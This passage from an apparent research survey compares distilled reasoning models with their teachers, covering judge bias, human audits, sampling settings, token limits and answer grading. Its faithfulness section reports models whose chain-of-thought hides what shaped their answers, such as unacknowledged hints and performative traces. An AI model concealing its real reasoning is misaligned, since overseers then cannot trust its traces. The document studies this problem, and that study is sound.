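Across four model families, responses received an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. The gap was 7.6 points for both Qwen (62.0% against 54.4%) and Yi (49.7% against 42.1%). Much of it may come from familiarity, because judges tended to prefer text to which they assigned higher probabilities, and they assigned higher probabilities to text from their own family. A teacher should likewise assign higher probabilities to text from its distilled student.

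Llama showed the least favouritism in that study, at 3.4 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families and that Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias seems to vary too much between families for a researcher to subtract a standard amount.

An unrelated judge is better. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge made by the same company as the model under test. For a distilled student, the rule should also exclude judges made by the teacher's company. Otherwise, a DeepSeek model could judge a Qwen student that had learned from a DeepSeek model.

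The medical audit meets this stricter standard, since none of its judges came from the Qwen or DeepSeek families. Kimi-K2.6 might still be biased towards DeepSeek's style, as models from different companies can share training data. But that bias would make the distilled student look better than it was, and the audit found that errors increased after distillation. A Qwen judge would have been a more serious problem, because a bias towards the base student's original style might have created that increase.

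### What human checks add

Comparing several judge models can't reveal a bias they all share, so Jiang and colleagues also asked two clinical experts to label 450 steps independently, 150 each from the base student, the distilled student and the teacher. The experts did not know which model had written a step or how the judge had labelled it. The sample was balanced across different kinds of step, so the researchers weighted the results to match how often each kind occurs in the full set of traces.

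| | Base student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |
| Judge model, all steps | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

The experts ranked the three models in the same order as the judge, which is good evidence that the steps got worse. They found fewer errors than the judge in every model. By their count, errors rose by about 13 points after distillation, while the judge found a rise of 17 points on a comparable set of steps, without headings and other structural text. The judge is probably too strict and may exaggerate the change.

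The human-labelled sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. If the steps were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for an increase of 13 points would extend about 10 points in either direction. The experts agreed closely, but this does not narrow the interval because they both labelled the same steps. Narrowing it to about 5 points in either direction would take roughly 600 steps from each model.

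The two experts also disagreed with each other on some steps. They gave the same label to 81.6% of them, for a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56, which limits how closely any judge model could be expected to match an expert. Nearly all the errors they marked were substantive, such as false medical claims, so their disagreements don't suggest that the errors were trivial.

Human labels can also separate favouritism from quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. If people prefer the responses 50% of the time, unrelated judges 54% and the related judge 60%, the estimated bias is 6 points. Without the human labels, a researcher could not tell whether the unrelated judges' 54% was too high. Most pairs of related models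 in *PRIMEAPE* showed a positive bias.

Similarly, Awuni and colleagues had two annotators compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them. The annotators agreed on 266 pairs. Accounting for their preferences did not reduce the estimated favouritism, so the favouritism was probably not just a reaction to better responses. To use this method on a distilled student, people would also need to label responses from the base student and a control student, because a style that the student picked up from its teacher can sway people too.

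## Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A trace can be entirely correct without showing how the model reached its answer. The model may compute the answer as soon as it reads the question and then write a sound argument for it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. The text of the trace can look the same whichever route produced the answer.

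The shortcut is a particular concern in distillation because fine-tuning teaches the student to write the teacher's trace and answer, but doesn't force it to use the trace to work out the answer. *SCOTT* (2023), an early method for distilling reasoning, was designed partly to address the risk that students treat writing the trace and giving the answer as independent tasks.

### One trace, two models

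Suppose a teacher and its student write exactly the same trace for the earlier water-tank problem:

> The tank gains 10 − 2 = 8 litres each minute. 96 ÷ 8 = 12. Answer: 12 minutes.

Any comparison of wording, structure or correctness would find a perfect match. Now a researcher changes the 8 in the first sentence to 6, deletes everything after that sentence, and has each model continue. The teacher writes:

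> 96 ÷ 6 = 16. Answer: 16 minutes.

The student writes:

> 96 ÷ 6 = 12. Answer: 12 minutes.

The teacher calculated its answer from the number in the trace. The student must have reached its answer another way, perhaps by memorizing the problem or by working out the answer while reading the question. The student's original trace was as correct as the teacher's but less faithful.

The continuation matters as much as the answer. If the student had written "Wait, 10 − 2 is 8" and then answered 12, the unchanged answer would have been evidence that it was using the trace. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) identifies this kind of doubt as a central way reasoning models recover from disruptions to their traces. A student that expresses doubt less often than its teacher might therefore recover less often, even if it relies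 on its trace just as much.

### The standard tests

Several of the usual tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The hint test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023).

| Test | What researchers do | Result that supports faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace short and ask for the answer immediately | The answer often differs from the one after the full trace |
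| Adding mistakes | Insert an error and let the model continue | The answer changes to fit the error |
| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | The benefit of the trace disappears |
| Hint | Suggest an answer in the question | If the model switches to that answer, its trace acknowledges the hint |
| Confidence tracking | Record the probability of the final answer after each step | The probability changes as the trace unfolds |

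Lanham and colleagues ran the first three tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. The model was clearly using the trace in one algebra problem, in which 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

How much the model relied on its trace depended on the task. Removing the trace changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Relying more on the trace did not always make the model much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, cutting the trace short changed the answer more often than on any other test except algebra, yet writing a trace raised accuracy by only 1 point.

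The hint test instead measures whether the model reports an influence on its answer. A trace can leave out a hint and still describe other reasoning the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection and applies the filler test to traces that failed the hint test, to see whether the answer still depended on them.

Scores on the hint test also depend heavily on how researchers run it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it 53.9% of the time if the hint appealed to someone's opinion, but only 35.5% of the time if it appealed to consistency. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9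 percentage points apart. A teacher's published score is therefore a poor baseline for its student unless both were tested with the same hints and the same judge, on the same part of the output.

### Distilled students and other models

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three students of R1 with three instruction-tuned models and two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science, the students' answers after a trace differed from their immediate answers 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the other reasoning models.

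Tracking the models' confidence gave a similar result. The instruction-tuned models were usually about as confident in their final answer before the trace as after it, while the students' confidence rose during the trace, often sharply and at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their traces.

That may be true, but the 65% probably overstates it. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 19% without a trace and 86% with one. A score of 19% is about what guessing would produce, and if a model guesses when it has no trace, its answer with a trace will differ about 80% of the time. Yet an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family scored 87% on these questions without a trace, so the student probably had the knowledge it needed. On a law school admissions test of reading comprehension,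 the student scored 86% both with and without a trace. A model trained to write a trace first probably responds badly sometimes when asked to answer at once.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, replaced the trace with a sentence stating that the model had finished thinking, and then let the model write its normal response. Having a trace raised the accuracy of three small students of R1 by about 10 points on MATH-500, compared with about 5 points for R1 itself. The models could still show some working in their responses, so these figures measure the value of the separate trace, not of written reasoning in general.

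Zhang and colleagues then found that the students attended substantially to the trace while writing the answer, and that some attention heads in the middle layers moved through it in order. In one case, a student dropped the constant term from an algebraic expression after writing "C is 0" without explanation. One head connected those words to an earlier, correct remark that 0r³ is 0. The student had apparently confused the r³ term with the constant.

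To test whether the answer depends on the trace, the researchers also used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They used pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. Patching a single token in the trace moved the student's output up to about halfway from one answer to the other.

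However, this token came from the phrase that ends the trace, where the student had already stated its answer. The experiment is good evidence that students carry the answer over from the end of the trace, but it doesn't test whether the earlier steps produced that answer. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the attention or patching experiments on R1 or on the base students, so we can't tell from their results whether the students learned to do this from their teacher.

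Results from the hint test point to a real difference between distilled and instruction-tuned models, though again not necessarily one that comes from R1. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two hints, a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and a block of metadata that contained an answer. These are the rates at which models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, corrected for random changes. The first figure in each cell is for common-sense questions and the second is for difficult science questions:

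| Model | Professor | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42% / 46% | 2% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2% / 11% | 1% / 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% / 43% | 41% / 17% |
| QwQ-32B, not a student of R1 | 42% / 41% | 72% / 33% |

The students acknowledged the professor hint much more often than the instruction-tuned models did, but so did QwQ-32B. As with the structure of traces, training for long reasoning may produce this behaviour regardless of the teacher. The smaller student almost never acknowledged the metadata hint, so a study that used only one kind of hint could have concluded either that this student acknowledges hints much more often than instruction-tuned models do or that it almost never does. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test R1.

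They also found that a trace's influence on the answer does not always match whether it acknowledges the hint. In the smaller students, traces that never acknowledged the hint still raised the probability of the suggested answer as they went on. In the other reasoning models, that probability was often high from the start, even when the trace acknowledged the hint. In this comparison, the students would score better than the other models on early answering but worse on the hint test.

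### A teacher and its own students

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested R1 and four of its distilled students, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions. At points throughout each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity), forced the model to answer early, and had a separate language model predict the answer from only the trace so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the separate model can, the tested model has probably settled on it before the trace shows it.

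This happened often with R1. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe and the reader improved together, which suggests that R1 was using the trace to work out the answer.

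On the MMLU questions, the larger the model, the more accurately the probe could predict its answer at the start of the trace. For the smallest student, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mostly in the second half. The gap between probe and reader was also smaller for smaller students, particularly early in the trace. So although the students learned to write like R1, their traces seem to be a closer record of how their answers formed than R1's are on the same questions.

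This could be an effect of model size rather than distillation. Lanham and colleagues had found that a 13-billion-parameter model relied on its trace more than a 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of eight tasks, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without a trace. Boppana and colleagues did not test base students or control students, and they used an updated version of R1 rather than the version that generated the students' training data.

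Their results give another reason to distrust early answering as a test of students. For much of the trace, the probe became better at predicting the students' final answers while the students' forced answers did not improve. A researcher using only early answering would have concluded that the students were still undecided, when their internal activity already pointed towards an answer.

Backtracking may be more informative than phrase counts alone suggested. Changes of direction and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step in R1 traces where the probe was not highly confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues did not report the same analysis for the students, so it is unclear whether the "wait" a student copies from R1 is also linked to uncertainty.

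Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared three students of R1 with instruction-tuned Qwen models of the same sizes. After each step, they estimated from the model's internal state whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace. The two matched on this share of steps:

| Size | Instruction-tuned model | Student of R1 |
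|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% |

The drop at 32 billion comes almost entirely from one of the seven tests, MMLU-Pro, where the match fell from 90% to 23%. Without that test, the average drop is about 1 point. All nine models in the study scored either around 90% or below 26% on MMLU-Pro, with no obvious relation to size or training. This split looks more like a measurement quirk than a difference in faithfulness.

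In the largest pair, the kinds of mismatch differed between the instruction-tuned and distilled models. Steps written after the model had apparently settled on its answer fell from 57.6% of detected mismatches in the instruction-tuned model to 37.4% in the distilled one, while strong disagreements between the internal estimate and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. This is only suggestive evidence that distillation caused the change, because the categories overlap and the instruction-tuned models were not the exact checkpoints from which distillation started.

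### Changing the evidence instead of the trace

Researchers can also change the facts on which a correct answer depends. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, gave models questions about scientific papers, then edited each paper so that it supported a different answer. A model that uses the paper should change its answer too. They tested a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters before and after several kinds of training:

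| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on edited paper | Keeps the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The last column covers only questions that each model answered correctly with the original paper. On-policy distillation made the student more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to the evidence in them. The share of its relevant claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8% to 57.0%. Comparison with the control, a student trained only on answers, shows that practice on these questions accounts for only a small part of the change.

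The student may not have inherited this habit from the teacher. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the teacher kept the old answer, and distillation seems to have strengthened preferences the student already had. It raised the rate of keeping the old answer by about 20 points in the quarter of questions where the base student most strongly favoured that answer without being given the paper, compared with about 5 points where this preference was weakest. When the teacher was shown exactly which passage determined the answer, its student kept the old answer only 14.8% of the time and was also more accurate on the original papers.

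### Why compare traces that may be unfaithful?

People such as the doctor in the earlier example read and reuse traces whether or not the traces are faithful. Comparing a student's traces with its teacher's is useful to them, as long as nobody presents the result as a comparison of how the two models reached their answers. A safety team that relies on traces to learn why a model acted needs the stronger kind of evidence, which shows whether the traces are faithful. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the traces of R1 and two Qwen models influenced their responses, but that the models seldom disclosed this.

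A trace's value as training data can differ from its value as an explanation. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), training a small Qwen3 model on traces with correct final answers raised its mathematics score from 19.1% to 38.5%, and training it instead on traces with wrong final answers raised the score to 38.4%.

How the teacher produced a trace can still affect the student. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on traces that a model wrote with and without seeing the correct answer first. The student trained on traces written with the answer visible scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it, which researchers can detect in a small sample of the text before training. When the model had to see the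 answer, telling it to derive the result before stating it recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

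## How do hidden traces, token limits and sampling settings distort the comparison?

A student's trace and its teacher's may be different kinds of text. Researchers can read every token that a student with open weights generates, but many commercial teachers provide only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it. People who publish collections of teacher traces often filter, shorten or rewrite them first. Even when both full traces are available, token limits and sampling settings can change accuracy and length more than distillation does.

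### Summaries in place of traces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw traces of their reasoning models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that responses include a summary of the reasoning only if the developer requests one. According to Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model summarizes the trace, and the newest Claude models omit the summary by default. Google offers only "thought summaries" for its Gemini models.

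Here is an invented raw trace for the earlier water-tank problem:

> The pump adds 10 litres a minute, so 96 ÷ 10 = 9.6. Wait, there is a leak. 10 − 2 = 8, and 96 ÷ 8 = 14. Check: 14 × 8 = 112. No, 96 ÷ 8 = 12. Answer: 12 minutes.

A summary of the same reasoning might read:

> I subtracted the leak from the pump's rate to get 8 litres a minute, then divided 96 by 8.

The raw trace contains an abandoned approach, two changes of direction and a false step. The summary contains none of these and is about half as long. If the raw trace came from a student and the summary from its teacher, a researcher would conclude that the student is wordier, backtracks more and makes more mistakes, even if the two models had reasoned identically.

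Wording and style are also hard to compare, because they come partly from the model that wrote the summary. A student trained on such summaries in effect learns from both the teacher and the summariser. If a company uses one summariser for several of its models, students of those models may resemble one another partly because of the summariser.

The length of a hidden trace is easier to recover than its text. OpenAI and Google hide the text but report how many reasoning tokens a model used. In one example in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic bills for the full trace, so its output token count, which includes the answer, is much closer to the trace's true length than the visible text is. Claude may skip reasoning on a simple question. A program that measures only visible text would record zero length both for a skipped trace and for a long one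 that the company withheld.

Hidden traces also limit which experiments researchers can run. Recent Claude models reject requests that supply the beginning of the response, which rules out the usual form of the continuation tests described earlier.

Researchers can partly solve this by having a single model summarise the student's traces in the same format as the teacher's summaries. This makes the texts more alike, but researchers can then compare only the main ideas. To compare errors, backtracking or sentence-by-sentence structure, they need a teacher that shows its raw traces. They can compare final answers whether or not the raw traces are available.

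### Filtered and shortened traces

Even with open teachers, the traces in a training set often differ from those the teacher writes during the test. For *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 traces from a Qwen3.5 teacher with 397 billion parameters. They kept only those that ended in the correct answer, and gave the teacher more attempts at questions it had missed. The remaining traces covered 416 of 420 simple arithmetic problems, but only 135 of 198 difficult science questions.

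A student trained on this collection has no examples of its teacher's traces on science questions the teacher can't solve. But a test will include questions like these, and the teacher will write traces that go wrong. If the student behaves differently from the teacher on these questions, that may be because the filter removed all the examples it could have learned from.

Griot and colleagues then had other models rewrite the traces more briefly. With Llama-3.3-70B as the rewriter, the average length fell from about 7,100 characters to 1,008. Students of different sizes that trained on the short versions wrote a median of 1,004 to 1,085 characters on test questions, almost exactly the length of their training text. Comparing them with the teacher's own traces would make it seem that they had learned nothing about how long to reason.

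It therefore helps to compare the student's output with both the text it trained on and new traces from the teacher on the test questions. The first comparison shows how well training worked, and the second shows how much the student resembles the teacher.

### Traces the teacher never wrote

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) replaced the teacher's traces entirely with generated ones. Wang trained a Qwen model, the generator, to reconstruct the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, from its questions and answers. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen traces from the generator's, and Wang then trained the two against each other. Finally, Wang gave the generator questions and answers from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and it wrote traces that led to those answers.

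Wang trained one student on 5,000 coding examples with these synthetic traces, and another on the same questions and answers with traces that came from Fable 5. These are their scores on two programming tests as training went on:

| Training step | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Fable 5's traces | 52.4% | 66.5% | 61.6% | 33.5% | 64.6% |
| HumanEval+, synthetic traces | 58.5% | 56.1% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
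| MBPP+, Fable 5's traces | 42.9% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 43.7% | 52.4% |
| MBPP+, synthetic traces | 53.4% | 56.4% | 59.5% | 58.2% | 59.5% |

The synthetic traces seem to have been at least as useful as the others. The evidence is stronger on MBPP+, where the student trained on them led at every checkpoint. On HumanEval+, that student finished only six problems ahead, and the other student led by 10 points at step 600. Wang trained each student once, and one of them lost almost half its HumanEval+ score between two checkpoints before regaining it.

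The synthetic traces may also have been compared with summaries rather than full traces. Wang describes the Fable 5 text in the public dataset as the model's real reasoning, but Anthropic lists Fable 5 among the models for which it returns only summaries of the reasoning or nothing. Summaries could be harder to learn from than full traces.

Whatever made the synthetic traces work, they are not evidence of how Fable 5 reasoned. The generator was trained only on Qwen traces and was given the answer before it wrote each trace, like the models described earlier. If Fable 5 had tried three approaches before finding one that worked, nothing in the generator's input would have shown it. A student that closely matches these traces resembles Qwen's reasoning, even though its answers came from Anthropic's model.

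A reader also cannot tell from a trace's appearance whether it is authentic. Wang asked a judge model how likely each trace was to be genuine Qwen reasoning. The average estimate was 0.66 for real traces and 0.68 for synthetic ones, and it rose to 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four synthetic traces.

### How much results vary between runs

Even with full traces from both models, a single run can mislead, because a model's traces and answers vary between attempts. The traces a run produces depend on the random seed, a number that sets the sequence of random choices the model makes as it writes.

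*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation for nine small reasoning models, including two students that DeepSeek trained from R1. One of its tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. Over ten runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, its standard deviation was only 0.3 points over three runs.

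The paper's text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably the range between the best and worst runs. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points.

Smaller values still cause problems. Suppose two students each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between single runs then has a standard deviation of

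√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

Two equally good students will therefore often score two questions apart. With ten runs each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 2.2 points, giving a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests. But more runs reduce only this source of error. Results on 30 questions are still weak evidence about performance on other questions, so the paired statistics described earlier are also necessary.

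When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models, some improvements disappeared. One project had reported that further training raised the scores of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student by 10 to 15 points. In the new runs, the project's three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, which the researchers could not distinguish from the original student's 28.7%.

The gains from distillation held up better. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, and OpenThinker, a student built from it using R1's traces, scored 30.5%. But two other students built from the same model, s1.1 and Bespoke-Stratos, scored 19.0% and 20.3%, which is too close to rank them. Most studies that compare an actual teacher's student with a control student are looking for a difference closer to this 1.3-point gap than to OpenThinker's 18.2-point gain.

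Hardware may also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME 2024 scores, averaged over several runs, differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Part of this is probably random variation. If each average comes from ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five averages will typically differ by about 4 points on identical machines. Running every model on the same hardware is an easy precaution, but it isn't possible if the teacher runs only on a company's servers.

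Repeated measurements of newer commercial models also vary. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many identical items a model can count before it usually gets the total wrong. They repeated the measurement around that limit five times for ten models. Nine of the models do not let users control the temperature, which determines how random the output is. For those nine, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the limit. Measurements that started from short sequences varied more, and a single one could differ from the others by 20% to 30%. They therefore do not interpret differences of that size between two models.

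### Should every model use the same settings?

Using identical settings for student and teacher looks like the fair choice, but it can put one of them at a disadvantage. Temperature, T, changes each token's probability p as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Sampling temperature changes how likely a model is to choose each token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. For example, if a model answers with a single token, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31. An exact copy of the model would agree with it 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5, and 100% at 0. An agreement score therefore means little unless the study also reports the temperature.

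Temperature affects accuracy too. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, varying it from 0 to 1 changed a model's average accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give higher peak accuracy but less stable results.

Developers also recommend or use different temperatures. DeepSeek tested its distilled students at 0.6, while OpenThinker-32B's developers used 0.7 and s1.1's used 0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. If a researcher set every model's temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible, a Gemini teacher might perform worse than usual, and its student could seem to have caught up.

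Some models don't let researchers choose the sampling settings. Anthropic's newest models return an error if a request specifies any temperature other than the default. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page states that the model ignores custom values. Ignoring them is worse than returning an error, because a study could report a temperature of 0 for a model that never used it.

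*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 22 models on tasks with simulated tools, using the same temperature of 0 and limit of 1,024 output tokens for every run. It also fixed the seed where possible, but Anthropic's models have no seed setting. The token limit is tight for a model that reasons at length, though generous for a short answer. The reasoning model QwQ-32B still came seventh of the 19 models in the main ranking, so the limit may not have mattered much on these tasks, but it would have cut off most traces on competition mathematics.

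Many models also have a setting for whether to reason at length at all. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested Qwen3 models with this setting on and off. Averaged over three sizes, these were the results on competition mathematics:

| Qwen3 models | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.8% | 53.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 5,510 | 18,013 |
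| Responses containing "wait" (4-billion-parameter model only) | 31.6% | 100% |

Both columns describe the same weights. If a study tested the base student with reasoning off and the distilled student with reasoning on, the difference would look like the result of very successful distillation.

A mismatch in reasoning modes during training can mislead researchers in the same way. Li and colleagues used a copy of the student as the teacher and gave it worked solutions. When the student trained with reasoning off while the teacher had it on, the student's accuracy with reasoning on rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. But it rose to 55.4% even when the teacher received no solutions, so most of the gain seems to have come from the difference in modes rather than from the solutions.

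Prompt format can also make the comparison unfair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message ends and the model's response begins. Some base models may do better without one, so a base student and its distilled version may need different prompts to perform at their best.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. Researchers should do this tuning on separate questions, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose they try 11 temperatures on the test itself and average ten runs at each, where single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best average will be about 2.5 points too high even if temperature makes no difference. A reasonable plan is to use each developer's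 recommended settings for the main comparison, then repeat it with identical settings where the models allow. If the result changes, it depends on the settings as well as the models.

### When a token limit cuts traces short

Researchers usually limit the number of tokens per response, and a model that reaches the limit may not have given an answer. Distilled students often write longer traces than their base models, so the limit can affect them more.

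Here is an invented test with 1,000 questions. The limit cuts off 2% of the teacher's traces, 1% of the base student's and 20% of the distilled student's. The last row shows what would happen if every model had enough room to finish:

| | Teacher | Base student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished traces | 980 | 990 | 800 |
| Correct answers | 833 | 740 | 680 |
| Accuracy if researchers drop cut-off traces | 85.0% | 74.7% | 85.0% |
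| Accuracy if cut-off traces count as wrong | 83.3% | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy with a higher limit | 84.3% | 74.5% | 76.0% |

If the researchers drop the traces cut off by the token limit, the student seems to have caught up with its teacher. If they count those traces as wrong, distillation seems to have made the student worse. If they raise the limit, they find that distillation helped slightly.

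Dropping cut-off traces makes the student look more accurate than it is, because models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well before the limit. Removing the longest traces therefore removes many of the student's failures. It also distorts measurements of the traces, such as their average length. If 80% of the student's traces finish and average 3,000 tokens, and the other 20% would have averaged 12,000, the true average is 4,800 tokens rather than 3,000.

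When a higher limit is too expensive, researchers can report a range for each model's accuracy. The distilled student's accuracy would be 68% if every cut-off trace led to a wrong answer and 88% if every one led to a right answer. The teacher's would be between 83.3% and 85.3%. These ranges overlap, so researchers could not tell from this test which model is more accurate.

Results from Griot and colleagues suggest that a token limit can reverse the result of a real comparison. They trained Llama students with 8 billion parameters on either the Qwen teacher's full traces or shortened versions, then tested them with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The students trained on full traces were more accurate overall but less accurate in mathematics. When the researchers trained all the weights, the full-trace student scored 67.1% in mathematics, while the shortened-trace students scored 70.2%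 and 68.1%. The difference was larger with LoRA, at 45.8% against 58.1% and 54.6%.

Griot and colleagues attribute the reversal to the token limit. It cut off 6% to 15% of all responses from the Llama students trained on full traces, mostly long mathematical ones, but at most 1% from the others. For two other students that rarely reached the limit, training on full traces gave better results in mathematics too. This explanation is convincing, though rerunning the Llama students with a higher limit would test it more directly.

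Hidden traces make it harder to notice when a model runs out of tokens. OpenAI warns that a model can use up its tokens before it writes any visible text, and the researcher still pays for the empty response. It suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer. Such a response is labelled incomplete, and a grading program should check for that label before it marks an empty answer as wrong.

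### Students that fail to stop

A higher token limit helps a model that needs longer to finish, but not one that is repeating itself. One of Griot and colleagues' smallest students (0.8 billion parameters) reached the limit on 23.1% of questions even though it was trained on shortened traces. Most of its responses were short, so the median length did not reveal the problem. The researchers suggest that it had learned the short format for most questions but lost control of when to stop on the harder ones. A student of the same size trained with LoRA on the same traces did not have this problem, so the teacher's text alone can't explain it.

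Students trained on answers without traces did much worse. Two of them, Qwen models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, reached the token limit on 99.9% of questions when all of their weights were trained. The smaller one answered only 0.1% correctly. Researchers therefore need to check that their control students can finish a response before using them to measure a teacher's influence.

In Wang's experiment, a student that learned directly from Qwen3.8-Max's traces and answers increasingly fell into loops, repeating sentences with small changes or deriving the same result repeatedly. Its MBPP+ score fell from 52.1% at step 900 to 14.3% at step 1,200. Wang speculates that models trained on the output of an already distilled model are prone to looping, but one training run isn't enough to establish that.

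Li and colleagues also found students that repeated themselves or never produced the token that ends a response. Others finished but wrote far more than before. When teacher and student both trained with reasoning off, the students' average response grew from 5,510 to 13,634 tokens, while accuracy fell from 15.8% to 15.2%.

Researchers can often tell slow reasoning from a loop by checking whether the end of a cut-off trace repeats earlier text, and by rerunning a sample with twice the token limit. Traces that still don't finish belong in the results, because looping is part of the student's behavior. If one teacher's students loop more than another's, they may have learned to do so from the teacher's text.

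### Finding the final answer

A grading program also has to find the answer in a finished response. Griot and colleagues used a typical sequence of rules. Their program looked for a boxed answer, then for markers and phrases such as "the answer is", and if it found none of these, for other numbers or letters in the text.

Fallback rules can create differences between models that gave the same answer. Suppose the teacher puts "12" in a box, and the student writes:

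> The tank takes 12 minutes to fill. Check: 12 × 8 = 96.

If the fallback rule takes the last number in the text, it records the student's answer as 96, which counts as both an error and a disagreement with the teacher. If the student then learned to box its answers, it would seem to have moved towards the teacher, as can happen with a raw checkpoint. The opposite can also happen, as Li and colleagues found when some of their students stopped boxing their answers.

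Fallback rules can also extract an answer from a response that never gave one. A trace that was cut off may contain 12 as an intermediate result, and the program could count it as a correct final answer. Checking whether the response is complete before looking for an answer prevents this.

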